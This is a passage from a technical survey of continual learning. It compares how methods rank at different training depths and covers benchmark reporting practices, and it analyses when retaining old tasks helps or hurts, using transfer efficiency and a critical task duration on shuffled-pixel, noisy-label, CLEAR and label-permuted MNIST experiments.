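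(The paper introduces DER as the method that adds feature extractors, but later describes it as replaying old outputs, which fits a different method with the same abbreviation.)

The top two methods stayed on top at every depth. Below them, synaptic intelligence fell from third place to last, while gradient episodic memory rose from joint last to third. A researcher who trained only the last block would have ranked these two in the opposite order from one who trained the whole network.

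Every method did better on CIFAR-100 when more of the network could learn, so Split CIFAR-100 rewards plasticity when the network starts from random weights and is given the task identity. On Fashion MNIST, all five methods scored 2 to 9 points lower with the whole network trainable than with only the last block trainable. The datasets probably differ because random features work poorly for classifying photographs but well enough for small greyscale pictures of clothes.

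Similar scores in the table can still come from different abilities. With all blocks trainable, synaptic intelligence and elastic weight consolidation finished 2 points apart. Average forgetting was 18 points for the first and 3 for the second. Adding nine tenths of the forgetting back to the average accuracy, as the identity for ten tasks suggests, gives an estimate of how well they first learned the tasks: about 79% and 68%. (The estimates may be slightly high, because forgetting counts from the best accuracy reached on a task.)

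Iordache and colleagues used the same settings at every depth, so some of the ranking changes may come from settings that suited one depth better than another. Synaptic intelligence, for instance, might have needed a stronger penalty when more weights were trainable.

### When standing still is the right policy

Kim and Han anticipate the objection that if the first 500 classes already give the network good features, there is little reason to change them, and leaving them alone avoids forgetting. They answer that a continual learner should improve its features even when the old ones are adequate, since otherwise a frozen network would do just as well. But if a frozen network does just as well, using it is the sensible choice, because it takes less compute and can't forget what it has learned.

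The reply fails for their own experiment, because joint training produced features about 8 points better than those of the methods whose features barely changed, and DER gained much of that. The reply is stronger for pretrained networks on Split CIFAR-100, where adapting the network could add at most 7 points and a method could easily lose more than that by forgetting. Panos and colleagues propose a measure, computed from unlabelled images, that would let someone predict before training whether adapting the network will help.

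A high average accuracy fits both a network that had little to learn and one that failed to learn what it could. To tell them apart, a paper would have to report:

- **A frozen baseline.** The same starting network, frozen from the start or after the first task, with a simple classifier such as class means or LDA.
- **Joint training from the same start.** The distance from the frozen baseline to this score is the room for improvement. If it is small, the benchmark can't show much plasticity whatever the method does.
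- **The features before and after.** Accuracy with an output layer retrained on all the data, for the first and the last stage, separates learning in the features from corrections to the output layer.
- **Accuracy for each group of classes.** The newest group needs its own figure, next to the older ones, so that a bias towards either is visible.
- **The starting point.** This includes the pretraining data, any classes they share with the benchmark, and which layers could train.

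The frozen baseline takes the least compute of these, since class means need only one pass through the training images. It would have shown that L2P's 83.8% on Split CIFAR-100 could be reached without learning new features.

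## When retaining old tasks hurts: pixel and label shifts compared

Average accuracy favors a network that freezes after its first classes, because all forgetting lowers the score. In practice, forgetting an old task does harm only if someone needs that task again. If nobody does, retaining it may even interfere with learning new tasks.

### Scoring a learner on what comes next

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single objective for continual learning, which is to maximize average performance on an endless stream of data as they arrive, with a fixed amount of computation per step. For a classifier, this is online accuracy over a very long run. Accuracy on an old task that never returns has no effect on this objective, and forgetting a task that does return lowers it only slightly if the learner relearns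 the task quickly.

A learner with unlimited computation would have no reason to forget, since it could keep all its data and retrain from scratch after every new example. Kumar and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computation should forget whatever won't help it in the near future. In one of their examples, a program predicts electricity prices in a world with only two seasons. A large network can learn both seasons' patterns once and keep them, but a network too small to hold both does better to relearn each pattern when its season arrives.

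A stream of MNIST tasks with both pixels and labels shuffled illustrates the argument. Each task has only 400 images. The first task returns every second turn, and each task in between appears only once. At each step, the network trains on 16 new images and 16 stored old ones.

- With 2,000 steps per task, a network with room for 1,000 stored examples forgot the one-off tasks, while a network with room for a million remembered them. Their online accuracy was about the same.
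- A network that wiped its weights and its store at each switch fell behind at 2,000 steps per task. At 20,000 it almost kept up, because relearning took only a small part of each task.
- When the hidden layers had 10 units instead of 1,000, wiping everything worked better. The network that kept its weights lost plasticity over the stream.

The small store probably had enough images from the returning task. It holds a random sample of the whole history, and half of that history is the first task, so about 500 of its 1,000 slots hold images from that task, which has only 400 distinct images. The first result therefore concerns only tasks that never return. The network can also identify the task from the shuffled pixels, so the shuffled labels never conflict. Remembering the one-off tasks was useless here, but it did not harm a network with enough capacity.

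### Joint training against a fresh start

Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, use the same objective to work out when remembering does harm. They call it the average lifelong error:

average lifelong error = (1/T) × the sum, over all T steps, of the expected error on the next data

They compare two learners that make the same number of updates with the same batch size:

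- **The joint learner** trains on a mixture of all tasks so far, weighted by how long each one lasted, and keeps its weights from task to task.
- **The fresh learner** trains only on the current task and starts again from random weights at every switch.

The joint learner also needs to store the old data, and the comparison doesn't count that storage. The transfer efficiency of a task is the fresh learner's average error during that task minus the joint learner's. A positive value means the old data helped.

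If the task lasts long enough for both learners' errors to settle, two effects determine its value. The instability I is the joint learner's settled error on the current task minus the fresh learner's. It measures the lasting increase in error from having to compromise with old tasks, and is unrelated to "stability" in the sense of retention. The transient error δ is the average amount by which a learner's error exceeds its settled level during the task, and is usually high for a network that starts from random weights.

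A learner's average error during a task is its settled error plus δ. Subtracting the joint learner's average from the fresh learner's gives

transfer efficiency = (δ_fresh − δ_joint) − I

The first part is the head start that old knowledge provides, and I is the price of keeping it.

### The critical task duration

The head start matters less as tasks get longer. Let Δ = N × δ be a learner's total excess error over a task of N steps. Once the learner has settled, Δ stops growing, so its average per step shrinks as 1/N. The instability doesn't shrink, because the joint learner pays it at every step:

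transfer efficiency = (Δ_fresh − Δ_joint) / N − I

Setting this to zero gives the critical task duration:

N = (Δ_fresh − Δ_joint) / I

Suppose the fresh learner's error stays 0.3 above the settled level for 1,000 steps, giving a total excess error of 300. With a total of 30 for the joint learner and an instability of 0.05, the critical duration is (300 − 30) / 0.05 = 5,400 steps.

| Steps per task | Head start per step | Instability | Transfer efficiency |
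|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 5,400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 27,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

Doubling the instability would halve the critical duration. If the instability is zero or negative, this argument shows no disadvantage for the joint learner at any task duration.

The derivation assumes that the error a learner settles at doesn't depend on its starting weights. Loss of plasticity breaks that assumption, as it did when Dohare and colleagues added CIFAR-100 classes in stages. The framework includes the error caused by conflicting data, but has no separate term for a network's reduced ability to learn.

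### Shuffled pixels and wrong labels on CIFAR-10

To vary the instability in a controlled way, Lanzillotta and colleagues built two kinds of ten-task sequence from CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 with one shared output head.

In the pixel shift, each task shuffles the pixels inside a central square and leaves the labels unchanged. The square is 16, 24 or 32 pixels wide, covering 25%, 56% or all of the image. In the label shift, the images stay the same and each task assigns new, wrong labels to 10%, 30% or 50% of the training images.

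Transfer efficiency fell as the shuffled square grew, as the share of wrong labels rose, and as tasks got longer. A 1/N curve fitted the decline with task length well in all settings, as the formula predicts.

Lanzillotta and colleagues expected label changes to cause more instability than pixel changes, because changing the labels gives the same image different correct answers in different tasks. They measured instability directly by training both learners to convergence and comparing their errors. They also used a method that takes less compute, in which they trained a separate network on each task and tested it on the others.

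| | Joint error minus fresh error | Cross-task measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels shuffled, 16-pixel square | −0.021 | 0.030 |
| Pixels shuffled, whole image | 0.001 | 0.300 |
| 10% of labels wrong | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 30% of labels wrong | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| 50% of labels wrong | 0.137 | 0.008 |

The direct measurement matches their expectation. Shuffling the whole image did not measurably reduce the joint learner's accuracy, which makes sense if the network can infer from the scrambled pixels which rule applies. Changing half the labels reduced its accuracy by almost 14 points.

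The cross-task measure is far higher for whole-image shuffling than for any of the label changes. Lanzillotta and colleagues say that the two measures give the same ordering, but that is true only within each kind of shift, and the cross-task figures for the label changes barely differ. The direct measure is more trustworthy here because it follows the definition. The cross-task measure can hardly detect a label conflict, because all the label tasks share one test set with the correct labels, and a network trained on any of them should do about equally well on it.

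This experiment also differs from label-permuted MNIST because its test set is clean. It assigns new labels to individual images, not to whole classes. Even when half the labels are wrong, a picture of a dog is still labeled "dog" about nine times as often as any other single label, and "dog" is always the correct answer in the test, so one network could be right in every task. The experiment measures how much changing label noise harms joint training, which is closer to the random-label tests than to a class permutation. The table also can't establish that label shifts in general are worse, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of the change from 50% wrong labels with that from a fully scrambled image.

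### Photographs that drift and data sets that share nothing

CLEAR is a collection of photographs from 2004 to 2014 in which familiar kinds of object gradually change in appearance. Lanzillotta and colleagues treated each year as a task and varied the number of steps per task.

| Steps per task | Fresh learner's average accuracy | Joint learner's average accuracy | Transfer efficiency | Estimated instability |
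|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 46.5% | 68.1% | +0.216 | −0.066 |
| 6,000 | 56.2% | 71.3% | +0.151 | −0.011 |
| 9,000 | 61.0% | 72.0% | +0.11 | −0.003 |
| 12,000 | 64.1% | 73.2% | +0.10 | −0.0006 |

Old photographs helped at every task length, but less as the fresh learner got more training steps. With an instability near zero, the theory predicts that the advantage shrinks towards zero without reversing. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe the decline as 1/N. The measured advantage fell more slowly than 1/N, which would have cut it from 0.216 to about 0.054 with four times as many steps. This is probably because the fresh learner hadn't settled. Its test error was still falling at the end of the tasks, even at 12,000 steps.

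They also built a sequence of five unrelated data sets, covering car models, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets, with 30 classes each. With 3,000 steps per task, the joint learner averaged 43.0% and the fresh learner 47.0%, so the transfer efficiency was −0.040.

Conflict between the tasks may explain only part of the deficit. The direct estimate of instability was 0.017, and if that figure holds at this task length, the remaining 0.023 must come from the joint learner's larger transient error, since it learned the new task more slowly than a network trained from scratch. One plausible cause is that both learners had the same batch budget, and the joint learner used part of its budget on old images.

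The largest loss was on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, where the joint learner's average success rate was 27% and the fresh learner's was 51%. The joint learner did worse even though it received a task identifier, so having one doesn't guarantee that a learner can retain old tasks without hurting its performance.

### Keeping only part of the past

Joint training amounts to forecasting that future tasks will resemble the average of past ones, and starting fresh amounts to forecasting that past tasks give no useful information about future ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest making the forecast explicit and training on whatever it predicts. Their simplest version trains on the last W tasks. They simulated linear models whose correct weights drift at random from one task to the next, and calculated the best W for each task length. The best W was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step,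 17 at ten steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at 1,000 steps, because longer tasks supply more data and leave less to gain from older ones.

A learner can also discard old data class by class. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) made versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which old classes return with altered images but the same labels. Their method detects which classes have changed and replaces their stored examples with a few current ones. It matched the accuracy of full retraining on newly labelled data with far fewer labels and much less computation. Keeping outdated images can thus hurt a network's performance even when no label has changed.

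### Where label-permuted MNIST falls

Neither Lanzillotta and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues tested label permutation by itself, so what follows is an inference from the framework.

With five label-permuted tasks of equal length and no task cue, contradictory labels limit the joint learner's accuracy to 55% with two tasks, 43% with three, 38% with four and 36% with five. Because it weights the tasks equally, its expected accuracy on the newest task is no higher than on the others. A fresh learner that recognises digits perfectly reaches 100%. The instability of the five tasks is then 0, 0.45, 0.57, 0.62 and 0.64, averaging about 0.46.

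Suppose the fresh learner guesses for its first 200 steps and makes no mistakes afterwards, for a total excess error of 0.9 × 200 = 180. Even if the joint learner had no transient error, the critical duration would be 180 / 0.46, or about 390 steps. The original experiment, by He and colleagues, used 1,000 steps per task. At that length, a network that retained all five labellings would do worse on the current task's data than one that started from scratch on each task. The 200 steps are a guess, but the fresh learner would have to guess for more than 500 steps to change the conclusion.

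Replay would hurt in the same way. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, a 2021 paper, points out that most replay methods assume a stored example keeps its class permanently. It gives the example of a recommendation system, where changes in users' preferences make some stored examples invalid. After a label permutation, about 90% of stored examples have the wrong label for the current task.

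Of what a learner retains from old tasks, only the old answers interfere with learning a new one. Kumar and colleagues consider a learner with unlimited memory that has stored the first task's images and labels. For each new task, it only needs to find out how the pixels and labels have been reordered. Identifying a new order of 784 pixels takes about 6,400 bits, compared with 22 bits for a new order of ten labels.

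Comparing joint and fresh learners can't isolate the value of keeping features, because the joint learner keeps both features and answers and the fresh learner discards both. A third learner would keep its weights but train only on the current task. Lanzillotta and colleagues expect it to reach the same final error as the fresh learner sooner, but they left experiments with it to later work. On label-permuted MNIST, it should beat both if it doesn't lose plasticity. The gains that Ramesh and colleagues got from applying decay only to the output layer are consistent with this.

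### Where Split CIFAR-100 falls

Split CIFAR-100's tasks don't contradict one another, so the labels don't force the instability above zero. In the 2017 experiments, learning earlier classes also helped with later ones, so retention should be more useful here than on label-permuted MNIST.

In *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested part of this inference. They trained a ResNet-50 on 20 tasks of five classes, with the task identity known. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the features and trained a linear classifier on them, using between 5 and 100 images per new class. Methods that had forgotten less gave better features for the next task. The two methods that forgot least and gave the best features also retrained on all the old data, so their better features may come from training on more images rather than from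 forgetting less.

The pattern had one exception when the network was pretrained on ImageNet. A method that trained the new output head before adjusting the rest of the network forgot more of the CIFAR-100 tasks than the two best methods, yet transferred better. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view because the method had kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, and so more of the earlier knowledge.

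Retaining old tasks can hurt learning even when they don't contradict the new one. In the tenth of ten equally long tasks, only a tenth of the joint learner's data concern the new classes. In the linear model of Lanzillotta and colleagues, learning anything the old tasks never involved can then produce up to ten times as much transient error. When they simulated tasks with nothing in common, the instability was zero, but the joint learner still did worse than the fresh one if the correct weights drifted far enough. CIFAR-100 tasks have a lot in common, so the disadvantage is probably smaller there, but no experiment has measured it on this benchmark with these two learners.

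The answer also depends on which images the learner will have to classify. Using average accuracy means assuming that every class will be equally common in future, which is reasonable for a classifier of everyday photographs.

### When memory matters for its own sake

Lanzillotta and colleagues claim only that full retention isn't always the best policy. They accept joint training as the right standard where memory matters beyond real-time performance, and note that caring about fairness or the worst case could favour different learners. An average over time gives little weight to rare events, so a learner could score well after forgetting something it needs once a year, even if the mistake would be serious.

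The exact formulas apply to models with quadratic losses. The experiments with deep networks support the same mechanisms but don't prove them. The analysis best fits domain-incremental learning, where the set of labels stays fixed while the data change, so it suits label-permuted MNIST better than a class-incremental test, where the list of classes keeps growing. Because both learners are extremes, the results don't show how methods such as elastic weight consolidation, or replay with a small store, would rank by average lifelong error.

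The same question arises for AI agents that store facts and user preferences. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that retaining information without revising it causes errors when facts or rules change. It recommends testing an agent before and after a change, and reporting both how fast it recovers and how much it damages abilities that should have stayed the same. Label-permuted MNIST changes nearly every answer at each switch and Split CIFAR-100 changes none, so neither can measure recovery and damage together. The EMNIST stream in which Ramesh and colleagues kept 24 of 47 labels fixed comes closer, but it would need separate scores for the fixed and changing classes.
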